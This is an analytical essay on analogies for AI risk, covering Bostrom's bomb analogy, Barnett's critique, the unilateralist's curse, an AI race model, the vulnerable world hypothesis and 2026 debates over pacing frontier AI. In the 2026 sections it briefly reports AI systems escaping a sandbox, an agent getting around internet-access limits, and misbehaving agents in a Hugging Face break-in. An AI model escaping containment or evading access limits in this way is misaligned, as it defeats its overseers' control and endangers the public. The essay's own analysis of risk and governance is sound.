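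The differences so far make the bomb analogy understate the danger of AI, but others make it overstate the danger. A gun fires for a small boy as readily as for a trained soldier, whereas developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can protect a foolish user from himself. This training fails often enough that nobody should rely on it alone, but a bomb can't be trained at all. AI agents can also misbehave in small ways before they do so in large ones. Developers can study these incidents, restrict what their agents may do, and train them differently. Children with a bomb can't learn this way, because they have no failure to study until it explodes. It is uncertain, though, whether developers will learn enough before something irreversible happens.

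The bomb analogy is an odd ending for Bostrom's book, since his main argument is about a machine with goals and a bomb has none. His other comparisons do involve something with goals. The owl in his fable has its own appetites, and in his comparison with gorillas, humans stand in for the AI. Someone who knows only the bomb passage could think that the whole problem is careless users.

Bostrom could answer that he had already spent several chapters on the machine and that this passage was about people. Bartha's test partly supports that answer. Unlike an advanced AI, a bomb has no aims, but this difference doesn't weaken the conclusion that people are not ready for such power, because people who cannot handle an inert object are unlikely to do better with one that acts. The difference does defeat the analogy if it is meant to show that wiser holders would be safe.

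A comparison can be useful even where it breaks down. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports that when people line up two cases, they tend to notice differences between parts that play the same role in both. Comparing AI to a bomb therefore makes it easy to notice that only a person can press the bomb's trigger, while an AI system might sometimes do the equivalent itself.

### Barnett's objection

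In January 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected more broadly to the habit of using analogies to discuss AI risk. He argued that people constantly mistake these analogies for arguments, and that writers often intend them as arguments. A vivid comparison can make its author seem to have a specific, credible model of how a future AI will behave when there is none. His ten examples included comparisons with an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and a spirit that programmers summon without knowing what will come. He accepted that many of them could be helpful in context but thought they established almost nothing important about how real AI systems work.

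He also thought that writers chose their comparisons selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had said in an interview that developing AI was like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but may tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have worked as well. He granted that one example is enough to show that a friendly young creature *could* turn dangerous, but it does not show that this is likely.

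Barnett also criticized the comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people do not try to spread their genes as widely as possible. Some writers infer that an AI may likewise end up with goals its developers did not intend. Barnett asked why they did not compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime. He cited an argument by Quintin Pope, another writer on AI, that the evolutionary case does not show a trained system behaving differently in a new setting. On this argument, people today are new learners trained from birth in different surroundings, rather than Stone Age people who have moved to them.

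According to Barnett, an analogy can explain a concept, evoke a picture, or serve as one example in a reference class, a set of similar cases that people use to estimate how often something happens. Only the last use can support a claim about probability, and only if the writer looks for every relevant case, including those that do not suit the argument.

Experiments give some support to his suspicion about selection. Gentner describes research in which people produced many more analogies when trying to persuade someone than when doing a memory task. In a later experiment, people had to build a persuasive analogy for a new situation. Seventy per cent used a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, when the situation resembled it on the surface, but only 30 per cent did when the two shared an underlying structure but looked different. Neither result is about AI, but if people produce analogies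 to win arguments, and find them partly by surface resemblance, those analogies are not a fair sample of the relevant cases.

The same objection applies to Bostrom's analogy. If the children had a bicycle instead of a bomb, they would be just as immature, but the worst likely outcome would be a broken arm. The catastrophe comes entirely from the choice of a bomb, and whether AI is more like a bomb or a bicycle is the question in dispute. Bostrom had argued separately that AI is dangerous, so he was entitled to choose the bomb, but someone who quotes the passage alone assumes the danger without arguing for it.

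### What his critics replied

Some of Barnett's readers agreed with most of this, but instead of banning analogies they would treat them as weak evidence, ranked below reference classes and explicit models. One reader added that the difference between an analogy and a reference class is a matter of degree. A set of past cases is a good reference class if everyone accepts that it is the right one, but if each side keeps answering the other's set with a different one, they are really trading analogies. The same reader thought it legitimate to answer an analogy with a rival one, provided that people soon moved on to asking how closely each resembles the real case.

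The argument over dogs and chimpanzees shows how an analogy can lead to important questions that researchers can investigate. One critic said that the golden retriever was the more selective example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas training does select AI models for it, so breeding is the closer match. This led them to discuss how much training resembles selective breeding and how well its results last, and they no longer needed the animal examples to do so.

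This ranking seems right, and it also shows where Barnett overstated his case. An analogy can give people a reason to investigate an idea without making the idea probable. Darwin, quoted in the opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, said that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but he used it as a reason to see how much the hypothesis could explain. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, guessed that pointed metal would attract both, and called for an experiment. Analogies can also give people a reason to investigate AI risk, but testing is harder there. Researchers can test how present AI systems behave, but they cannot safely run the experiment that would show whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. On that question, people can keep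 using an analogy long after they should have replaced it with something better.

In another reply, a critic argued that people should not fault an analogy for matters it was never meant to cover. The critic noted that physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and that Shakespeare compared a person to a summer's day. Readers accept Shakespeare's comparison even though a summer's day cannot hold a conversation. AI is like aliens in some ways and unlike them in others, so whether the comparison misleads depends on what the speaker is using it to show. The critic also complained that Barnett had taken his ten examples out of context, so readers could not tell whether the original speakers had used them well.

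Barnett accepted the principle but said that people applied it unevenly. In his experience, readers who worry about AI object much more to comparisons with domestic animals than to comparisons with aliens, although people have met domestic animals but never an alien. One answer was that someone who compares AI to aliens at least admits that nobody knows what AI will do, while a familiar comparison encourages overconfidence. Barnett replied that the word "alien" brings something quite definite to his mind, including a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

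The principle agrees with Bartha's test, and Barnett's reply does not refute it, because that reply is about people who apply it unfairly. But the principle protects an analogy only when the speaker has said what the point is. The bomb passage has many parts, including the ticking, the separate triggers, the reach of the blast and the missing adult. Bostrom does not say which of them he would defend as literal claims about AI, so his readers may reasonably ask about each one. The principle also does not protect an analogy that persuades people through a feature that does not fit. A speaker who frightens an audience with a sudden blast has relied on the blast, even if he later explains that he only meant to illustrate ignorance.

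One critic replied that nobody can avoid analogies, citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that people cannot think without them. If someone calls AI a "system", listeners draw on their experience of other things called systems, and some of that experience will mislead them. Another critic pointed to a comparison in Barnett's own post. Barnett had described future AI systems as being "born directly into our society", learning its concepts and making friends with people, and the critic said that this reassured readers by making them think of children. On this view, an open analogy is more honest than a hidden one because readers can see and question it. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument, and he added a paragraph to make that clearer.

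Even if Hofstadter is right that all thought relies on comparison, his claim does not support any particular analogy, because good and bad reasoning about AI would both rely on it and people would still need a way to tell them apart. One researcher in the discussion suggested checking whether an analogy can be restated without the comparison. He said he could do this for every analogy in his own work, in something like computer code, so that each served only as shorthand. The bomb analogy's point about ignorance passes this check fairly well, since anyone can describe ignorance without mentioning children. Its point about the explosion does poorly, because without the bomb it is a disputed forecast about how fast AI will improve.

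A more recent critic found the opposite fault in people who warn about AI. When opponents point out that electricity and the internet did not end in catastrophe, those people answer that AI is different in kind and that past cases do not apply. The critic objected that no evidence could count against such an answer. A commenter replied that conceptual reasoning is sometimes the best available, and that AI has a much clearer way of replacing human thought than electricity had. This is a good reply because the commenter names the difference and explains why it matters. But someone who dismisses the history of electricity because AI is unique cannot then use the bomb analogy as evidence.

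A commenter in a separate discussion of AI and dangerous germs suggested limiting such analogies with the words "in that". The commenter was happy to say that AI is like biological weapons in that countries may pursue it without appreciating what happens if it escapes their control, but strongly opposed saying that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate germs. The same words can limit Bostrom's analogy. People who build AI are like children with a bomb in that they cannot predict what it will do and may be unable to undo the result. The analogy fails in that growing wiser would not be enough to make AI's builders safe.

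## Why is a danger in many hands harder to control?

Simple arithmetic shows how much of Bostrom's pessimism about the children comes from their number. Suppose that N people each hold a trigger, that each has a probability p of setting off the harm, and that they do not influence one another. One holder leaves the trigger alone with probability 1 − p. All N of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one causes the harm is:

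total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder runs a 1% risk, the total risk is 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten and about 63% with a hundred, even though no holder is more careless than before. To bring the total for a hundred holders back to 1%, each would have to be about a hundred times as careful, cutting their own risk to about 0.01%. Risk also builds up over time. Ten holders who each run a 1% risk every year face a total risk of about 63% over ten years.

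Real holders are not equally careful. If nine of them each have a risk of 1% and the tenth has a risk of 20%, the total risk is about 27%. Making the nine perfectly safe would lower it only to 20%, while taking away the tenth holder's trigger would lower it to about 9%. Careful holders can therefore do little to lower the total risk unless they change what the careless one does.

### When one holder's conduct affects another's

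The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent, and the result can change greatly if they are not. If a hundred people's bombs all have the same model of safety catch, there might be a 1% chance that the design is faulty and every bomb goes off, and a 99% chance that none does. Each holder still has a 1% risk, but the chance of at least one explosion is also 1%, not 63%. If the hundred people instead draw lots and the loser must press the trigger, each again has a 1% risk, but an explosion is certain.

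AI developers are somewhat like the people with the same safety catch, because they use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If these incidents have a common cause, the formula overstates the chance that at least one developer will fail. But a common cause also makes it more likely that several will fail together, leaving no careful developer able to help.

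Rivalry can raise p, the risk from each holder. If ten holders would each pose a 1% risk alone, but rivalry makes them hurry and each one's risk rises to 3%, the total risk becomes 26%.

In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can change the odds, and a careful company can improve its rivals' odds too. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. If he is right, one holder's caution lowers everyone's p. However, the evidence is his account of his own company, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

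### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful, well-meaning people can do harm when any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but they destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and only one had to misjudge the consequences for the damage to happen.

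The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Some bidders overestimate an item's value and others underestimate it, but the highest bidder wins, so the winner may have paid too much, as Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016). Similarly, when anyone in a group can act, the person who does tends to be the one with the highest estimate of the action's value. That estimate tends to rise as the group grows, even if the average estimate stays accurate.

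Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do harm, with a true value to the world of −1. Five developers each estimate that value, with a random error that follows a standard normal distribution. Errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, and about two-thirds are smaller than 1. Each developer wants what is best for everyone and releases the model only if their estimate is above zero. This requires overestimating the value by more than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one developer releases the model about 58% of the time.

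If three of the five must agree, at least three have to make the mistake at once, and the chance falls to about 3%. The table adds two more decision rules and shows what happens to a good act with a true worth of +1 under each rule.

| Who decides | Chance that a bad act (−1) happens | Chance that a good act (+1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
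| Any three of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

One person chosen in advance makes far fewer harmful decisions than five people who can each act alone, although that person's judgement is no better than theirs. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest person may decide, which they don't expect anyone to adopt. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all the bad acts, but it also blocks a good act more than half the time, because one pessimist is enough to stop it. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and the veto in the United Nations Security Council can produce it.

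One party can also spoil a pause in AI development. If a pause is worth +1 and needs all five developers to join, the last row applies, and the pause fails 58% of the time even though each developer wants the best for the world.

If greater maturity halves the five developers' typical error but each can still act alone, the chance of the harmful release falls from 58% to about 11%. That is a large improvement, but the risk is still more than three times as high as it would be under a majority vote among the original, less accurate five. People who want to make AI safer therefore need to consider who can act without the others' consent, as well as how wise the developers are.

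Even without a vote, a person who knows about the curse can correct for it by reasoning that her decision will matter only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that her estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how far above zero an estimate should be before someone acts on it, assuming that good and bad acts are equally common beforehand. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, using it cuts the chance of the harmful act from about 50% to about 9%, while somebody still does the good act about 94% of the time. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse isn't a flaw in all agents who act collectively. But to use the threshold, people must know roughly how many others could act and how reliable everyone's estimates are, and they must apply it to themselves honestly.

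Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They do not have to change their minds, only to "comply in action, defy in thought." American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar.

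The three authors also raise an objection from history. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. The authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse happened to correct for too little of it. A later post makes the same objection in its title, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*.

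That reply is reasonable, but it makes their advice depend on whether a particular group is already too timid, which is hard to measure. The case for conformity is stronger when an act can't be undone, such as releasing an open-weight model, because a developer who wrongly holds back can still release it later.

It is also unclear who should vote. Some parties lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving them out skews the vote. A vote among frontier developers would be skewed in this way, since it would exclude everyone who declined to build frontier AI because it seemed too dangerous.

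### A race in which precautions cost speed

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good and that it does not matter who acts. Neither assumption fits companies that compete for customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models self-interested teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster. When μ is large, capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does.

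A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same level of safety, s, and has a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but this matters only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), up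 to a maximum of 1, so teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or more enmity between them.

The paper also solves the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, its formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
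| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in all three rows, but it can also make disaster less likely. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to a little over 1% with five.

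In the model, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Accurate knowledge does harm because a team can use it to work out exactly how much safety it must give up to stay in front. This danger is separate from the usual worry about a race, which is that each competitor imagines the others to be further ahead than they are. However, if enmity between the teams and the importance of skill are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

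When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. Suppose e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. It can maintain a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. The team in second place could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth about 0.3, so the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the lead were half as large, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.3.

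These percentages describe an imaginary race and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications, such as assuming the same level of enmity between all teams and having teams move straight to equilibrium instead of reacting step by step. Only the first AI matters in their model, so nobody learns from a smaller accident. The teams also know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are, which real developers do not. If developers have to guess, the winner may well be the one who most underestimates the danger, and the unilateralist's curse then applies to the race as well.

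The clearest practical lesson from the model is to reduce enmity between teams and, in most situations, to merge them. Merging also puts more power in fewer hands, a drawback the model leaves out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They have an interest in thinking so, but the concern is serious. A developer with no rivals can take its time, but nobody can easily correct it if it uses that time badly.

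### The urn of inventions

Both models involve a small number of parties. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if a technology let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it has no way to put a ball back.

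Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

In that history, Szilard cannot tell his colleagues why they should keep quiet without revealing the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, students will wonder why, and some will work it out. Once people know the method, the authorities have to confiscate glass and batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. The formula for N holders shows why Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. If only one person in a million were willing to use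 such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He proposes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade, a threshold well short of an existential risk.

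The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate, especially when national security is involved. Control is therefore weak within states as well as between them. Third, people have diverse motives. Many pursue money or power, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. This third feature differs from the immaturity of Bostrom's children, because a person who wants to destroy a city may understand the weapon perfectly well.

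One objection is that the urn makes invention look like a blind draw. People choose what to study and can sometimes develop a defence before the threat. Whether a ball is black also depends on what else people have drawn. A new virus that would devastate a world without vaccines might do much less harm in a world that could make a vaccine within weeks. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a period of vulnerability can end once protective technology becomes good enough, but that weakens the picture of a ball whose colour is fixed before anyone draws it.

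Another difficulty is that no run of good luck could refute Bostrom's hypothesis. Someone who has drawn a thousand white balls may still draw a black one next, and the hypothesis sets no date by which that must happen. The historical record is also ambiguous. It may show that humanity was lucky, as Bostrom believes, or that black balls are rare, or that societies handle dangerous inventions better than his description of the default condition suggests. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That modest claim survives both objections, but it provides less support for the global surveillance and governance that he thinks a vulnerable world might need.

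Few organisations can afford the enormous data centres needed to train the most capable models, so frontier AI in 2026 does not yet resemble easy nukes. Bostrom also describes a subtler kind of black ball, a technology that strengthens people's incentives to do harm, such as a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. The contest to build superintelligence is closer to this second kind, since the few parties able to compete fear coming second. If open-weight models became capable enough to cause mass destruction, they could bring AI nearer to the easy-nukes case, because so many people would have them.

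### Slowing down in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether competing developers would hold back. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this promise. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that, when capabilities are public, the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

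*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company without computing power to spare may give up less by delaying a training run, though this does not show that the safety concerns were a pretext.

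The same month, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he now wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. With current models, he argued, researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

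He was not proposing to stop training. His plan, which links to an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
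3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depend on its rivals or on governments. Replies to the essay showed the same division. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's race to the top, because a rival copied a precaution within days. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also supported the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from misuse by its users, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

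Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. On this evidence, each side still treated the other's success as a serious loss, which is enmity in the race model's sense.

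The person making the proposal also drew doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Limiting the pace of development can benefit the leading company, so its support for a limit is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a follower's would be.

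OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, also called for common rules, with shared ways of measuring AI and reporting incidents. A company may cut corners because it suspects that its rivals are doing so, and credible reports of their precautions could remove that reason. Reports of how capable their AI systems are could instead give it a reason to cut corners. In the race model, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. The model doesn't show the benefit of reporting precautions, because its teams have no doubts about one another's precautions.

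Later in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* (2026), a Turkish report, says that this followed several security failures, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI later said that the pause had seriously hurt its competitive position, and argued that common standards were essential to keep more cautious companies from falling behind. In early December, it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

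### Fourteen days or ninety

On 30 November both companies published new proposals. Amodei's were more detailed, and he wanted to limit how quickly AI systems could help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

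Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because OpenAI stopped after things had gone wrong. But Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days his company will accept alone, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint depends on rivals. Competition may not explain all of it, since he calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may grow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the proposal, quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By its account, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was waiting.

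Other critics thought the delay was far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström had described the proposal as slowing to 50. After the second, he thought 85 was more accurate. He wanted the driver to stop. He supposed that AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Six delays of 14 days would add up to 84 days, which would be useful but much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

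It is also hard to check how much restraint there was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training starts. Its writer believes the company did move something, because it also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The writer notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in September and November, and recalls an earlier pledge to slow down that applied only if every rival did the same. He had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse.

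The embedded evaluators were supposed to make such promises easier to verify. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given them full employee-level access, partly to protect trade secrets. A competitor deciding whether to slow down therefore still has to rely heavily on trust.

The same blogger wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, he keeps building because collective control is weak. If he would not, he and the people who want to stop disagree about whether building AI is worth the risk, and an enforceable treaty would not settle that. Amodei has given reasons of both kinds, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but also that the benefits are great and that he believes people can build it safely.

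## Is AI one hazard or many?

A treaty to stop people building dangerous AI would have to define what it banned. That would be easy for a bomb, which does its harm in one event and one place, and has one remedy, keeping it from going off. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that people use in many ways across the economy, and its harms differ in cause, speed and victim.

A company that sorts job applications with AI may reject good candidates because of an unintended bias. The harm falls on one applicant at a time, and most never find out. A fraudster who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice intends the harm, and the victim can lose their savings within an hour. If AI takes over most translation, translators may lose their livelihoods over several years while their former customers are happy with the change. Discrimination law might help the applicants and better checks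 at banks might help the fraud victims, but neither would help the translators.

The objection to Bostrom's analogy is that it replaces all these harms with a single object and a single blast. People who accept the analogy will look for one remedy and may overlook any harm that does not resemble an explosion. The objection does not imply that AI is safe, since many separate harms could together be very bad.

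### Weapon, strategic asset or electricity

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five themes. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people can use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a cause of existential risk). Maas also listed the issues that each comparison brings to policymakers' attention. The table takes three of his comparisons about uses and adds measures that governments commonly take in response to such concerns.

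| AI as | Concerns that Maas lists | Measures that suit those concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Spread, tracing, terrorist attacks, the laws of war | Bans on some uses, limits on who may have it |
| A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states, global spread, the balance of power | Export controls, treaties, inspections |
| A generally enabling technology, like electricity | Use in every industry, who gains, capital against labour, inequality | Rules for each industry, public investment, redistribution |

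Bostrom's bomb is closest to the weapon, but in much of the politics of AI, people treat it as a strategic asset. A government wants a strategic asset because it fears a rival will get it first, so it won't give the asset up unless the rival does too. People argue about electricity's price, its safety standards and the villages that still lack it, but hardly anyone asks who should be allowed to have it.

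Maas writes that a comparison cannot be wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but this is too generous to comparisons used to make predictions. Someone who expects AI to take forty years to change the economy, because electricity did, has made a forecast that may turn out to be false. Maas gives better practical advice, which is to ask which other comparisons a speaker could have chosen and what each one leaves out. The bomb comparison leaves out the slow harms and the people who suffer them, while the electricity comparison leaves out the possibility that an AI agent will pursue a goal by means that nobody approved.

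### An atomic agency for AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that nuclear models dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic risk from AI. The heads of AI companies make the comparison too. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a mid-2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, describes an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work on the atomic bomb. In reply, Hassabis recommended an international institution for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a guide. In September 2026, the Colorado television station Denver7 reported that Elon Musk had pointed back to his 2014 post saying that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

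The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the agency measures and tracks all the nuclear material in a country's territory, uses seals and cameras to detect tampering, and sends inspectors on a schedule that depends on the type of facility and the amount of material there. These checks support the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, countries with nuclear weapons promise to work towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology.

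In 2023, several academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In most of the detailed proposals, inspectors would track advanced computer chips instead of uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that this is attractive because chips, like nuclear material, have civilian and military uses, cost a great deal to produce, can be counted and come from a small number of suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

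Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall that an inspector can find, whereas a trained AI model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Tracking the chips used for training could show who is able to train a powerful model, but not who already has a copy of one. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and the AI Frontiers commentary cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so any fixed limit on chips would go out of date. Maas gives a precedent from the 1990s, when American export controls on "high-performance computers" used thresholds that assumed the technology would change far less than it did.

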